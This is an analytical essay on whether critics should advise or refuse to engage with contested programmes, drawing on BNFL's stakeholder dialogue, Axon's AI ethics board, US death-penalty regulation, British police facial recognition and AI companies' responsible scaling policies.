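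The dialogue's influence is easier to trace for plutonium. A participant told CAG Consultants that BNFL had at first avoided discussing alternatives to MOX fuel because this might undermine its strategy. The working group got BNFL to collect information from its American subsidiary, which had studied other options, and then criticised the study BNFL produced. The participant thought the dialogue was "pushing at what may have been a slowly opening door". Another member pointed out that the coming clean-up body would make the government responsible for the plutonium, so BNFL could afford to consider options it would once have dismissed as unprofitable. The critics probably prompted the study, but several things could explain BNFL's willingness to act on it.

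In October 2001 ministers ruled against the critics and allowed the MOX plant to open. That month the environment minister, Michael Meacher, told Parliament that the dialogue was meant to contribute to BNFL's policy, not his department's (Hansard, 2001). The critics were therefore negotiating with a company that couldn't decide on its own the matter they cared about most.

Opponents working from outside did not stop the plant either. Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace went to court, and in December the Court of Appeal let it open. The groups said the judges had at least established that construction costs must count when the government considers future nuclear projects, according to *Green groups win "partial victory" at Sellafield appeal* (2001). In the ruling, as quoted by The Independent, the court called it absurd to count money BNFL had already spent on this plant. The plant performed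 badly and closed in 2011. The dialogue's critics did no worse on MOX than the outsiders did in the same years, and they also got a plutonium study.

CAG Consultants, the evaluators, could not determine how much the dialogue achieved. Everyone still taking part thought it had influenced BNFL, but few could say how much, and people outside it were less sure it had. Nobody had recorded the company's position at the start, and many recommendations had no dates or milestones. The evaluators received completed questionnaires from 27 of 145 current members and only 4 former ones, so they heard mostly from people who had reason to think their time had been well spent.

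Critics who stayed in the dialogue named several gains. Lowry valued the information it made public, including that Sellafield held about 80,000 kilograms of plutonium, when 5 kilograms is enough for a bomb. BNFL and some green groups jointly appointed an expert to survey radiation at a site where the company worked, which Rupert Wilcox-Baker of BNFL said would have been inconceivable five years earlier. One respondent to the 2002 survey said the dialogue had made their group more sophisticated. These gains helped critics understand the program, and some probably helped them oppose it.

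The gains were hard to keep once the meetings stopped. The participants sent their recommendations to 15 organisations, and all but one replied. The replies were broadly supportive, but The Environment Council's *Final Report to the Main Group* (2005) noted that not all of them gave confidence that the organisations meant to act. The monitoring group then closed down, leaving follow-up to individual participants. McGlynn, who had co-ordinated the dialogue at the company, later wrote in *An introduction to the BNFL National Stakeholder Dialogue* that the experience did not seem to have carried over to the bodies that now run the industry.

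In January 2025 the British government decided to immobilise its civil plutonium, as the working group had urged in 2003. By then the MOX plant had been closed for more than a decade and successive governments had failed to find another use for the material, so the decision is stronger evidence that the group's advice was right than that the dialogue changed policy.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Its members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. Most were reformers rather than opponents of the company, but a majority came to oppose one of its projects outright.

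The board advised Axon on products before the public knew about them, so it had more access than BNFL's critics ever had. In 2019 it recommended against adding facial recognition to body cameras. Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being but kept researching it. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members also credited the board with the withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, was founded by Barry Friedman, who chaired the board.

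The company's decision not to sell face matching was a negative reform in Mathiesen's sense, because it kept a whole capability out of the product. The board's advice best explains why the company gave up the feature everywhere, including places where no law required it. Legal pressure was also an influence. San Francisco had banned city agencies from using facial recognition a month earlier, and California soon barred it from police body cameras for three years.

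The board then spent more than a year on Project ION, a Taser that could be mounted on a drone or robot. Axon proposed a narrow pilot in which police would use the weapon only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. The board drafted safeguards in case the company went ahead. These would prohibit an autonomous weapon, require officers to try to calm the situation first, and require police to get approval from elected lawmakers.

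In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. According to the Policing Project, the majority accepted that the weapon might save lives and that Axon was willing to adopt real safeguards. But they objected to relying on safeguards at all, because some police agencies do not enforce their own rules, so even a good policy would not prevent abuse. They also worried that the weapon would make force more common, and that police would use it most against Black people and other marginalised groups.

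Members knew that the company could overrule them. But on 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to station in schools and other public places, with live camera surveillance to direct them. The board had never considered this plan, and had warned Axon against such surveillance for years. Friedman told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*) that he had "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required.

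Nine of the twelve members resigned. Only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had supported it and still objected to how Axon behaved. The company halted the project within days.

The halt is the strongest evidence in this case that insiders can keep their power to apply pressure. An 8–4 vote in private had not stopped the announcement, but the resignations made news because the members had seen the plans and worked with the company for years. Outside the board, EFF (2022) had also urged people to challenge Smith in an online question session, and it thanked both the public and the board members when Axon backed down. Both kinds of pressure came within the same few days, so it is impossible to tell how much either would have achieved alone.

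The board's access had somewhat limited public debate, however. The board was only starting to write its public report when Axon made its announcement, so for more than a year the people with the best-informed objections had raised them mainly with the company.

### Axon since the resignations

The halt was temporary. In April 2023 Axon said it still saw opportunities for robots carrying "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, The Markup reported. Axon had not shipped a Taser drone by then and described the idea as early research. In 2024 it bought Fusus, whose software combines live feeds from public and private cameras for police.

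Axon replaced the board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which reviews a limited number of products a year. The company calls it independent, but one of Axon's executive vice presidents leads it. In 2023, The Markup found no reports or operating principles from the council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there. A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, complained that Smith had still not committed to following the council's advice.

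In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that Axon had returned to face matching. Police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun a trial of Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Officers did not see the matches during their shifts, because staff were to review them afterwards. Smith called the trial early field research, not a product launch. Friedman said the technology first needed more public debate and outside vetting.

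The company's restraint on face matching had lasted six and a half years, including more than three after the board collapsed. That is a substantial result for an advisory body with no legal power. But the company could withdraw its promise by itself, a weakness that AI companies' responsible scaling policies share. Ryan Calo, a law professor and former board member, told The Markup that ethics was good but that "law needs to be a backstop".

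### The case for refusing

The journalist Andy Rowell set out the campaigners' case against dialogue in *Dialogue or Deception* (1999), a year after BNFL's dialogue began. He argued that companies like meeting with critics because the meetings divide the critics. He described a public relations strategy that sorted activists into radicals, opportunists, idealists and realists. Under this strategy, the company isolates the radicals, teaches the idealists to be realists, and gets the realists to agree with it.

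Rowell added that companies often set the agenda beforehand. In 1997 and 1998 Shell invited about 90 groups to workshops on a gas project in the Peruvian rainforest. The groups could discuss how the project should go ahead but not whether it should, and they disagreed over whether to attend. Shell later dropped the project for economic reasons. He thought campaigners should agree on their own aims first and negotiate only from a position of strength.

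His example of successful refusal was the U'wa, an indigenous people in Colombia who rejected all talks about oil drilling on their land, and he wrote, prematurely, that the oil companies had backed down. Occidental later drilled a test well near their territory and gave up the concession in 2002 after finding no oil. The U'wa's refusal raised the cost of the project and kept international attention on it, but did not stop the drilling by itself.

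British environmental groups refused on a larger scale in September 2007, when the government was consulting the public on new nuclear power stations. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, WWF, the Green Alliance and CND all withdrew, according to Electrical Review's *Green groups pull out of Brown's nuclear consultation*. They called the consultation a sham that would rubber-stamp a decision Prime Minister Gordon Brown had already made, and said it neglected the alternatives. The BBC's *Groups pull out of nuclear debate* quotes them as saying it was not a "fair and full debate". They withdrew the day before just over a thousand selected members of the public were due to give their opinions at meetings across the country.

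The groups had good reason to be suspicious. In February the High Court had ruled for Greenpeace that an earlier consultation was "manifestly unfair", because the government had not given people enough information to respond intelligently. Staying in the second consultation might have weakened a later claim that this one was also unfair, and would have let ministers say that the main environmental groups had taken part.

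The withdrawal did not change the policy, and in January 2008 the government backed new nuclear stations. Greenpeace had achieved more by winning in court, which forced ministers to consult again. But that win depended on a legal right to proper consultation. Opponents of a private company's products seldom have such a right, so they have fewer other ways to influence the company if they refuse to talk.

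### The reply: others will write the rules

Supporters of taking part reply, as EFF reasoned in Oakland, that the rules will be written whether or not critics are involved. Both cases here support this. BNFL's dialogue continued for years after Greenpeace left, with reflectors representing Greenpeace, and after a board at Axon resigned, the company replaced it with one under its own executive.

This argument is stronger for a critic who can change the rules than for one who can only make them look better. BNFL and Axon did not have to follow their critics' advice, and they didn't follow it on the decisions that mattered most to those critics, the MOX plant and the school drones. The argument is also weaker when the critic's presence might win over a council that would otherwise reject the program.

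Critics can also leave a forum without refusing all contact. When Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the French network Sortir du nucléaire walked out of the European Union's nuclear energy forum, they complained that its discussion papers ignored the scientific literature they had submitted. They said the forum had lost its legitimacy and should close, according to Friends of the Earth Europe's *NGOs walk out of industry dominated nuclear talking shop*. But they planned to keep dealing directly with the European Commission, governments and the industry. That way they kept some of their access without lending their names to the forum.

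EFF separated advising from campaigning in another way at Axon. Jennifer Lynch, who directed its surveillance lawsuits, sat on the company's ethics board in a personal capacity. EFF itself made no commitment to Axon, so when the company announced its drones, EFF was free to campaign against them while Lynch was still on the board.

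## Legitimation: whether safeguards make an opposed program harder to end

Critics can also strengthen a program while staying fully independent of it. The ACLU sued Detroit's police instead of advising them, but the police can now defend their use of facial recognition by pointing to rules that the ACLU negotiated and a federal court enforces.

Legitimation happens when a program gains public or legal acceptance because of its safeguards or who helped write them. Unlike co-optation, which weakens the critic, legitimation changes what other people think of the program, so it can happen even when the critic has given up nothing. An outright opponent may even legitimize a program more than a friendly adviser would, because people assume that a rule she won from the police must be strict.

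### How safeguards might prolong a program or shorten it

The argument that safeguards prolong a program has two premises: that safeguards reduce visible abuses, and that most people who turn against a program do so because of such abuses. If both are true, safeguards shrink the opposition, and the program lasts longer than it would have without them.

Minnesota's death penalty shows how much a visible abuse can matter, since it might have lasted longer if a sheriff had not botched a hanging. *Entrenchment and/or Destabilization?* (Steiker and Steiker, 2012) recounts that an 1889 law required the state to hold executions in private, in the early morning, with very few witnesses. Almost two decades later, the sheriff got the length of the rope wrong. The condemned man, William Williams, fell to the floor, and deputies had to prop him up while he strangled. Newspapers printed the story despite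 the law, the governor recommended abolition, and the legislature ended the death penalty in 1911.

The rival claim is that safeguards hasten a program's end. They cost money and slow the program down. They also create records of its failures and assign people to look for them, which may make abuses more visible. Officials may eventually decide that the program is no longer worth the trouble.

Both claims can be true of the same safeguard at different times, because it reassures people quickly but its costs build up slowly. A test therefore has to cover a long period. Courts have regulated the American death penalty in detail since the 1970s, and the Steikers, who want it abolished, have changed their minds about the effect of that regulation.

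### Rules in place of abolition

In the 1960s the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights law group, began challenging death sentences across the country on every constitutional ground it could find. By 1967 it had halted executions. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972) the Supreme Court struck down the existing death penalty laws by five votes to four, mainly because they gave juries no guidance about whom to sentence to death. Only two justices thought the punishment unconstitutional in every case. Thirty-five states passed new laws, and in 1976 the Court upheld three of the five it reviewed.

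The litigators wanted abolition but got a body of rules. A state must now use specific aggravating factors to narrow the group of murderers who can face the death penalty. The jury must be free to consider anything in the defendant's life that counts in favour of mercy. The Court later barred states from executing people who were juveniles at the time of the crime, people with intellectual disabilities, and people whose crimes against individuals, such as rape, did not involve a killing.

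In 1995 the Steikers argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that these rules had helped to stabilise the death penalty. The rules were complicated enough to look strict, and they led courts to overturn many sentences, but they did little about arbitrary or racially biased sentencing. Jurors, prosecutors, governors and the public could assume that somebody else was checking the sentences.

The best evidence in Steiker and Steiker's *Should Abolitionists Support Legislative "Reform" of the Death Penalty?* (2002) is about clemency, the power of governors and pardon boards to spare a condemned prisoner. The paper cites figures showing that states executed 261 people and granted clemency to 204 between 1960 and 1970, then executed 281 and granted clemency to 20 between 1985 and 1995. That is what one would expect if governors had started leaving the hard decisions to the courts. But governors in the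 later period also faced voters who were frightened of crime, so they had reason to refuse clemency whatever the Supreme Court was doing. In New York in 1994, George Pataki unseated Governor Mario Cuomo after promising to bring back the death penalty.

### Which reforms abolitionists should support

By 2002 the discovery of innocent people on death row had produced a wave of reform bills, and the Steikers asked which of them abolitionists should back. They distinguished two dangers. The first, which they called legitimation, is that a reform may do little but make the system look much fairer than it is. The second, entrenchment, is that a reform may bring a real improvement, so that people feel better about the system and stop scrutinising it. Here, "legitimation" covers both.

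An example of the first danger came from Texas, where prosecutors helped shape a bill exempting people with intellectual disabilities from execution. Under the bill, the jury would have decided whether a defendant had such a disability only after voting that he should die, when jurors were least likely to be sympathetic. Texas could have announced that it did not execute such people while continuing to do so. The governor vetoed the bill, saying that existing law was enough.

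DNA testing was a harder case, because it can save an innocent person's life. But few murders other than those involving rape leave DNA that could prove innocence. Steiker and Steiker worried that the public greatly overestimated how many wrongful convictions the tests would reveal.

They recommended three kinds of reform that should keep criticism alive:

| Reform | Example | How it could go wrong |
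|---|---|---|
| Building institutions | Public offices of specialist death penalty defenders | Congress stopped funding similar offices in 1995 because it saw them as too abolitionist |
| Collecting and publishing data | The race of jurors whom lawyers reject | The data may be reassuring |
| Setting a date for review | Public hearings on a reform after some years | A reform that expires may be impossible to pass again |

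The data can also reassure people too much. A 2001 study found that race had no significant effect on death sentences in Nebraska, though the victim's wealth and the county did affect them. The *Omaha World-Herald* headed its editorial "Nebraska is Acquitted". In Washington state, published findings had the opposite effect. A commission had been screening defence lawyers there since 1988, but a newspaper found that nearly a fifth of capital defendants over two decades had court-appointed lawyers who had been, or were later, disbarred, suspended or prosecuted.

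None of the three reforms fits Mathiesen's idea of a negative reform, which removes part of a system. They add to the system by supplying evidence and people who know how to use it. Defence lawyers had a serious objection to choosing reforms this way. They thought abolitionists had a duty to save whoever they could now, even if that made abolition less likely. Steiker and Steiker replied that a lawyer must never trade away a client's interests, but that a movement still has to divide its effort between present cases and long-term aims.

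### The reversal of 2012

Courts imposed an average of 314 death sentences a year from 1994 to 1996, but 98 a year from 2009 to 2011. After this decline, Steiker and Steiker concluded that the regulation they had blamed for stabilising the death penalty had also helped to undermine it.

Their explanation starts with lawyers. Before the 1970s, a lawyer with no special training might defend a capital case and argue almost entirely about guilt. Once the Court required juries to consider mercy, lawyers had a reason to investigate the defendant's whole life, and over time some came to specialize in this work. By 2003 the American Bar Association's guidelines called for a team with an investigator and an expert in mitigating evidence. Trials became much more expensive, and juries spared defendants even in notorious cases, such as a man who had helped carry out the Oklahoma City bombing.

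Appeals stretched the time between sentence and execution from weeks or months to years or decades. The long wait weakened the claim that executions deter crime. It also gave lawyers time to prove the innocence of some prisoners whom the older, faster system would have executed. States had to pay to hold prisoners under tight security, which in California cost about $100,000 a year more per death row prisoner than ordinary imprisonment. Prosecutors began to seek death sentences less often, and New Jersey, New Mexico, Illinois and Connecticut repealed their death penalties.

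The Steikers missed this in 1995 because most of the costs had not yet arrived. Many states still capped defence lawyers' fees in the early 1990s, and the Supreme Court did not overturn a death sentence for poor defence work until 2000. For about two decades, states had the reassurance of regulation without its full cost.

New Jersey went through the same process faster. In the early years after it restored the death penalty in 1982, prosecutors sought death in more than half of eligible cases. The state's highest court upheld the law in 1987, but *Little Furmans Everywhere* (Steiker and Steiker, 2022) reports that the court overturned 31 of the 32 other death sentences it reviewed over the next five years. The court also had experts compare sentences across cases, which slowed every appeal. Prosecutors sought death less often, and the state repealed the law in 2007 without having executed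 anyone under it.

New Jersey's rules were much more demanding than the federal ones, so its repeal of the death penalty supports the idea that a program is less likely to survive strict safeguards than ones that only look strict. But New Jersey was never very committed to the death penalty, and a governor had vetoed its return in 1978. That weak support may have made both a strict court and repeal more likely.

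Steiker and Steiker still thought that some court rulings stabilised the death penalty. For example, Nebraska's legislature came within one vote of abolishing it in 2007. The state's highest court banned the electric chair in 2008, and the following year lawmakers voted by a wide margin to restore the death penalty using lethal injection. But the drugs eventually became scarce and expensive, and some states authorised the electric chair again.

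### Objections to the Steikers' account

The simplest objection is that crime explains both the rise and the fall. Support for the death penalty was lowest in 1966 and highest in 1994, and it fell after murder rates did. The Steikers replied that the number of death sentences per murder had also fallen, so the decline was not only due to fewer murders. But people who feel safer may be more willing to spare a murderer, so lower crime could reduce that rate without any help from the courts.

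Life imprisonment without parole is also a problem for the Steikers' explanation. They called it probably the most important single cause of the fall in death sentences, since jurors no longer had to worry that a murderer might be released. But the safeguards that abolitionists won from the Supreme Court did not produce it. Hardly any state had the sentence before the 1970s, and states, including some with no death penalty, adopted it mostly to be tougher on crime. Abolitionists tended to support it and Texas prosecutors resisted it for years, so both sides seem to have understood that it might reduce death sentences. The safeguards therefore deserve less credit for the fall than a short version of the Steikers' argument would give them.

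The right comparison is also hard to choose. Bandes (2018), in *All Bathwater, No Baby*, a review of the Steikers' book on the death penalty, cites the legal scholar Deborah Denno's question, "compared to what". If the Supreme Court had left the old laws alone in 1972, the death penalty might have faded away, because executions had stopped and death sentences were already falling. If the Court had abolished it outright, the backlash might have been just as strong. Nobody knows what would have happened, and the stakes are large. On 19 November 2026 Texas carried out the 1,693rd American execution since 1976, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Execution List 2026* (2026).

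The latest figures on death sentences fit the Steikers' account, but those on executions do not. The peaks and the 2016 figures in the table below come from Steiker and Steiker's *Abolishing the American Death Penalty* (2017). The death sentence figures for 2024 and 2025 come from JURIST's *1,600th modern US execution carried out as death row population continues decline* (2024) and *US juries increasingly rejecting death penalty* (2025), and the 2026 count comes from the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

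| Year | New death sentences | Executions |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 315 (1996) | 98 (1999) |
| 2016 | 30 | 20 |
| 2024 | 26 | 25 |
| 2025 | 22 by mid-December | 47 |
| 2026 | 12 by the end of June | 39 by 19 November |

Florida carried out 19 of the 47 executions in 2025, the highest national total since 2009, according to Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026). It had carried out only one in 2024. Dallas (2026), in *There was a surge in executions in 2025*, also points to the Trump administration's support for the death penalty and the end of moratoriums in states such as Arizona. Texas is bound by the same Supreme Court rules as Florida, but its judges set fewer execution dates in 2025 than in any year for at least three decades, according to Axios' *Texas' use of the death penalty declines* (2025). Federal safeguards evidently leave state officials a lot of control over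 how many executions take place.

The Supreme Court has also become less willing to intervene. It refused every request to stop an execution in 2025, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI Year End Report 2025* (2025). If court supervision had been the main thing reassuring the public, support for the death penalty should now be falling. Support was at 52%, the lowest in fifty years (Death Penalty Information Center, 2025), but it had been falling since the 1990s, when the Court was more active.

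Executions can also surge while the death penalty declines, because states are carrying out old sentences. The two men whom Texas and Florida executed on 19 November 2026 had waited 28 and 27 years. With so few new sentences, states will eventually run short of people to execute, unless juries impose more. In 2012 the Steikers thought the main remaining questions were when and how the death penalty would end. Fourteen years later that looks too confident, but the regulation seems to have made new death sentences rare without stopping a determined state from carrying out old ones.

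### Live facial recognition in Britain

British police use live facial recognition by pointing cameras at a street and comparing every passing face with a watchlist. If the software finds a likely match, it alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. Liberty, a civil-liberties group that wanted the technology banned, brought the main court challenge on behalf of Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man. He believed South Wales Police had scanned his face while he was Christmas shopping in 2017 and again at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018.

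In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. The judges found three defects:

- The force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.
- Its data protection assessment wrongly assumed that the scanning did not infringe people's right to privacy.
- It had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

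The court rejected the claimant's argument that the scanning was out of proportion to its benefits. Police could therefore fix each defect it found by writing better documents and running tests, and the ruling gave them a fairly clear list of what to do. Liberty had won the case without joining any committee or agreeing to any compromise, and it went on asking for a ban.

In 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, published national guidance on watchlists and on where to use the cameras. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, then tested the facial recognition software used by South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police, with volunteers walking past the cameras. In 2023 it reported that, at the setting police had chosen, the software recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist who passed the cameras.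 With 10,000 people on the watchlist, it raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000. Differences by race and sex were not statistically significant at that setting, though at lower settings the software raised more false alerts for Black people. South Wales Police resumed using the cameras after the report.

Use then grew quickly. The Court of Appeal had estimated that South Wales Police scanned about 500,000 faces in some 50 deployments during 2017 and 2018. British police scanned nearly 4.7 million in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, according to a 2025 investigation by the *Guardian* and Liberty Investigates, Liberty's journalism unit. The Metropolitan Police alone scanned more than 3 million in the year to September 2025 and reported ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people.

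Much of this fits the argument that safeguards prolong a program. Police have repeatedly cited the laboratory's results when critics raise bias, which they could not have done before Liberty's case made checking for bias a legal duty. False alerts are also the kind of abuse that makes news, and they are now very rare relative to the number of people scanned. Liberty also objected more broadly to police scanning crowds of people they don't suspect of anything, and more accurate software doesn't address that objection.

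But other causes were already encouraging wider use. In January 2020, seven months before the ruling, the Metropolitan Police announced that it would begin using the technology regularly, and both Conservative and Labour governments have supported it. The software was also improving. The ruling may even have slowed the spread for a while, since South Wales Police stopped using the system and had to collect evidence before it could start again. The pandemic emptied the streets at about the same time, though, so the pause is hard to attribute to the court alone.

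Some evidence also supports the rival claim. In December 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published the laboratory's tests of different software, which police use to search a national database for a face from a photograph. At one setting, the software returned false matches in about 5.5% of searches for Black people and 4% for Asian people, compared with 0.04% for white people. Testing had exposed a serious failure, as the rival claim predicts. But the Home Office responded by buying a replacement algorithm, so the failure became a reason to improve the program rather than end it.

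That month the government also opened a consultation on a specific law for police facial recognition, with a single body to oversee it. Critics had complained for years that no such law existed. The government wanted clear rules partly so that police could use the technology much more widely. In August 2025 it had announced ten more camera vans for seven police forces, and in January 2026, before the consultation closed, it promised in a policy paper on police reform to raise the number to fifty. Liberty had asked the government to halt the expansion in the meantime. As in Oakland in 2014, the measure that would limit the program would also authorise it, but this time the program was expanding before the limits were in place.

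### The committee on radioactive waste

British ministers used a committee's advice more directly to support a program that some of its members opposed. In 2003 the government set up the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management to recommend what to do with the country's most hazardous nuclear waste. Its members included Pete Wilkinson, who had helped found Greenpeace in Britain, and Andrew Blowers, a social scientist who had fought plans for a waste dump in Bedfordshire.

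In July 2006 the committee recommended burying the waste deep underground, but only where the local community was willing, and storing it securely until a site was ready. Its recommendations covered only existing waste and the waste that existing plants were already bound to produce. The committee wrote that they were neither a red nor a green light for new reactors, and that new waste raised different political and ethical questions because the country could still choose not to create it.

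The committee had good reason to worry about how ministers would use its advice. In 1976 a royal commission had advised against a large nuclear program until someone had shown that long-lived waste could be contained safely, and waste had been one of the opponents' strongest objections ever since. The government backed new nuclear stations in a white paper in January 2008. It concluded that deep burial would also suit the new waste, and was satisfied that effective arrangements would exist to deal with it. Blowers, who later led a campaign against a new nuclear plant at Bradwell in Essex, argued that the government had misused the committee's work.

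The committee gave ministers an answer to the objection about nuclear waste that did not come from the industry, but its advice did not cause the government's change of policy. Tony Blair was publicly arguing for new nuclear stations before the committee finished. The members who opposed nuclear power were a minority, and the recommendation would probably have been much the same without them. Many nuclear engineers already preferred deep burial. The government approved a new station at Hinkley Point in Somerset in 2016, although nobody had found a site for the underground store.

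This case is stronger evidence of legitimation than the facial recognition case, because ministers relied on the committee's advice in the document authorising the program. It also shows that a written disclaimer gives a critic little protection. The committee could state what its advice covered but had no legal means of stopping ministers from applying it more widely.

### Telling legitimation apart from growth that would have happened anyway

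A program that grows after it gets safeguards may have been growing already. Showing legitimation requires evidence that the safeguards changed a decision about the program, or changed opinion enough to affect one.

Comparing a program's growth before and after a safeguard is a start, but it works badly when the program has little history. South Wales Police had been using live facial recognition for only about three years when it lost in court. A comparison with similar places that did not get the safeguard is better, as long as the reason they did not get it does not also affect growth. New Jersey's strict court is an example of this risk.

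Researchers could test the effect on opinion by telling a random half of a survey sample about a program's safeguards, then asking everyone whether the program should continue. If the half told about the safeguards were more supportive, the first part of the argument would be true for that program. The researchers would need to describe the safeguards accurately, including what they don't cover, because the Steikers were concerned about people who believe a safeguard does more than it does. The survey could not show that the extra support kept the program running.

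Records of how officials decided are better evidence for that, especially when an undecided or hostile official explains a vote. An example from New York favours the rival claim. In 2004 its highest court struck down the state's death penalty over a flaw in the jury instructions that lawmakers could easily have fixed. The Assembly's speaker, Sheldon Silver, had voted for the law in 1995. He held hearings instead of passing a fix, and explained that many people were now "willing to accept life without parole", Steiker and Steiker report. A committee then refused to send the bill to a vote. Similar evidence for the opposite effect in Britain would be a minister or police chief who had doubted facial recognition and came to support it because of the guidance or the laboratory's tests.

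## Conditional pauses in AI companies' safety policies

Several AI companies have promised something like a pause if their own models fail a test, and the first did so six months after opponents publicly called for a pause. British police never promised to switch off their cameras if the software failed a test.

A conditional pause is a company's promise to stop developing or releasing a model if a specified warning sign appears before specified protections are ready. The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked instead for a general halt, in which every laboratory would stop its largest training runs whatever its own tests showed. A conditional pause lets work continue until a test shows that it is dangerous, whereas a general halt puts the burden of proof on showing that it is safe to continue.

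### How the policies work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first such policy that September and called it a responsible scaling policy (RSP). OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies under other names, and there were twelve such policies by the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

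A company writing one of these policies starts with a capability threshold, a description of something a model could do that would make it much more dangerous. One threshold under discussion in 2023 was the ability to help most people with a life sciences degree make a biological weapon. The company then lists the protections it needs before it handles such a model. These might include filters that block harmful answers, and security strong enough to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. The company has to stop work only if a model crosses the threshold before the protections are ready.

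The warning has to come before a model crosses the threshold, because thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists. Anthropic's first policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Each test therefore had to flag models far enough below the threshold that the next one, with four times as much effective computing power, would not cross it. Nobody could predict very exactly how much more dangerous the extra computing power would make a model, so the size of this margin was partly a guess.

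Anthropic sorted its models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. In 2023 it set out protections for level 3 and promised to define level 4 later. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. Under the framework, the company will not release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently" reduced the risks, but the framework has no numerical standard for "sufficiently". If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

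These policies can change what a company does without making it pause. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed its level 3 threshold, so it released the model with the level 3 protections. The policy had given Anthropic's engineers a reason to finish those protections in time. Supporters could say the policy had worked as intended, while pause campaigners could point out that Anthropic had not paused.

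### The dispute of October 2023

Within weeks of Anthropic's first policy, people who feared the same catastrophes were publicly arguing over whether to support it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called good RSPs "pauses done right". He argued that researchers could already test whether a model could do something dangerous, but had no reliable test of whether a dangerous model would behave safely. Companies could therefore keep building while capability tests showed that their models were too weak to do great harm, but would have to stop once only a safety test could rule out that harm. In his view, this gave a pause a clear beginning and end. Hubinger said he was glad that others were making stronger demands. He wanted the public to press companies on their policies and governments eventually to make them mandatory.

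One of Hubinger's critics worried that asking for measurable criteria would push companies towards whatever they could already measure, and that a long list of passed tests would make everyone overestimate how well they understood the models. Another thought companies might reinterpret the policies when a pause became expensive, perhaps with a regulator's approval. Hubinger agreed that this was a serious danger and said it was a reason for more public scrutiny.

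Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defended RSPs as a compromise, although he said the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. He saw a more than 10% chance that AI with the wrong goals would end up running the world if companies built powerful AI soon. His ideal was a global pause, backed by regulation and possibly lasting decades, that covered chip production and better algorithms as well as large training runs. But he worried that campaigning for it would produce a partial pause instead. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others, or a government might ban only large training runs, so that other improvements continued and progress leapt forward when the ban ended.

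A conditional pause could attract people who thought the danger was remote, because they would expect the condition never to be met. Karnofsky thought this wider agreement was more likely to lead to well-designed law. He accepted that governments might treat company policies as sufficient, and said regulation should end up stricter. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

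Simeon Campos, founder of the nonprofit SaferAI, compared RSPs with risk management in other dangerous industries and found that they left out the first step, deciding how much risk is acceptable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects a reactor design to keep the chance of core damage to about 1 in 10,000 a year. AI companies' thresholds described abilities but gave no probability of harm, so an outsider could not tell whether a model just below a threshold was safe enough. Campos asked why a company should worry if most life sciences graduates could make a weapon with a model's help, but not if 10% of them could.

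He also objected that the companies had no systematic way to look for dangers they had not thought of, and said that nuclear accidents often surprise engineers. The 1972 reactor hearing had a similar gap, since it considered only broken pipes and the 1979 accident began with a stuck valve. He also disliked what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company exceed its limits if less careful rivals are about to do something worse. He argued that every company thinks it is more responsible than its rivals, so any of them could use the clause to set its limits aside.

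When Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew about level 3 models, some put the chance of human extinction above 1% a year, with estimates as high as 5%. This informal poll is weak evidence for these figures, but it shows that a model could satisfy Anthropic's policy and still seem intolerably dangerous to informed people.

The harshest criticism was about honesty. Leahy and Gabe were campaigning to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They said that many people in AI safety privately believed all AGI development should stop, but publicly endorsed RSPs because a stop seemed infeasible. They called this lying for personal gain. They also said that AI companies were using the endorsements against them in meetings, where people told them they were a minority voice.

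The most popular reply was that a person can want a $20 minimum wage and campaign for $15 without lying, as long as she is honest about her preference. Another commenter suggested that some supporters may have disagreed that work should stop. Both replies are reasonable, but Leahy and Gabe were right about some supporters. Karnofsky, a leading supporter of RSPs, confirmed in his statement that he wanted a pause. So did Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation that METR grew out of and whose silence Leahy and Gabe had singled out. He wrote that an enforced global pause would reduce the risk further.

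After that month, both men's views were public. Karnofsky said several people had told him it would help if he spoke up, so this kind of pressure probably prompted him to do so. Politicians could then know that some of the policy's supporters considered it second best.

### Whether campaigners shaped the policies

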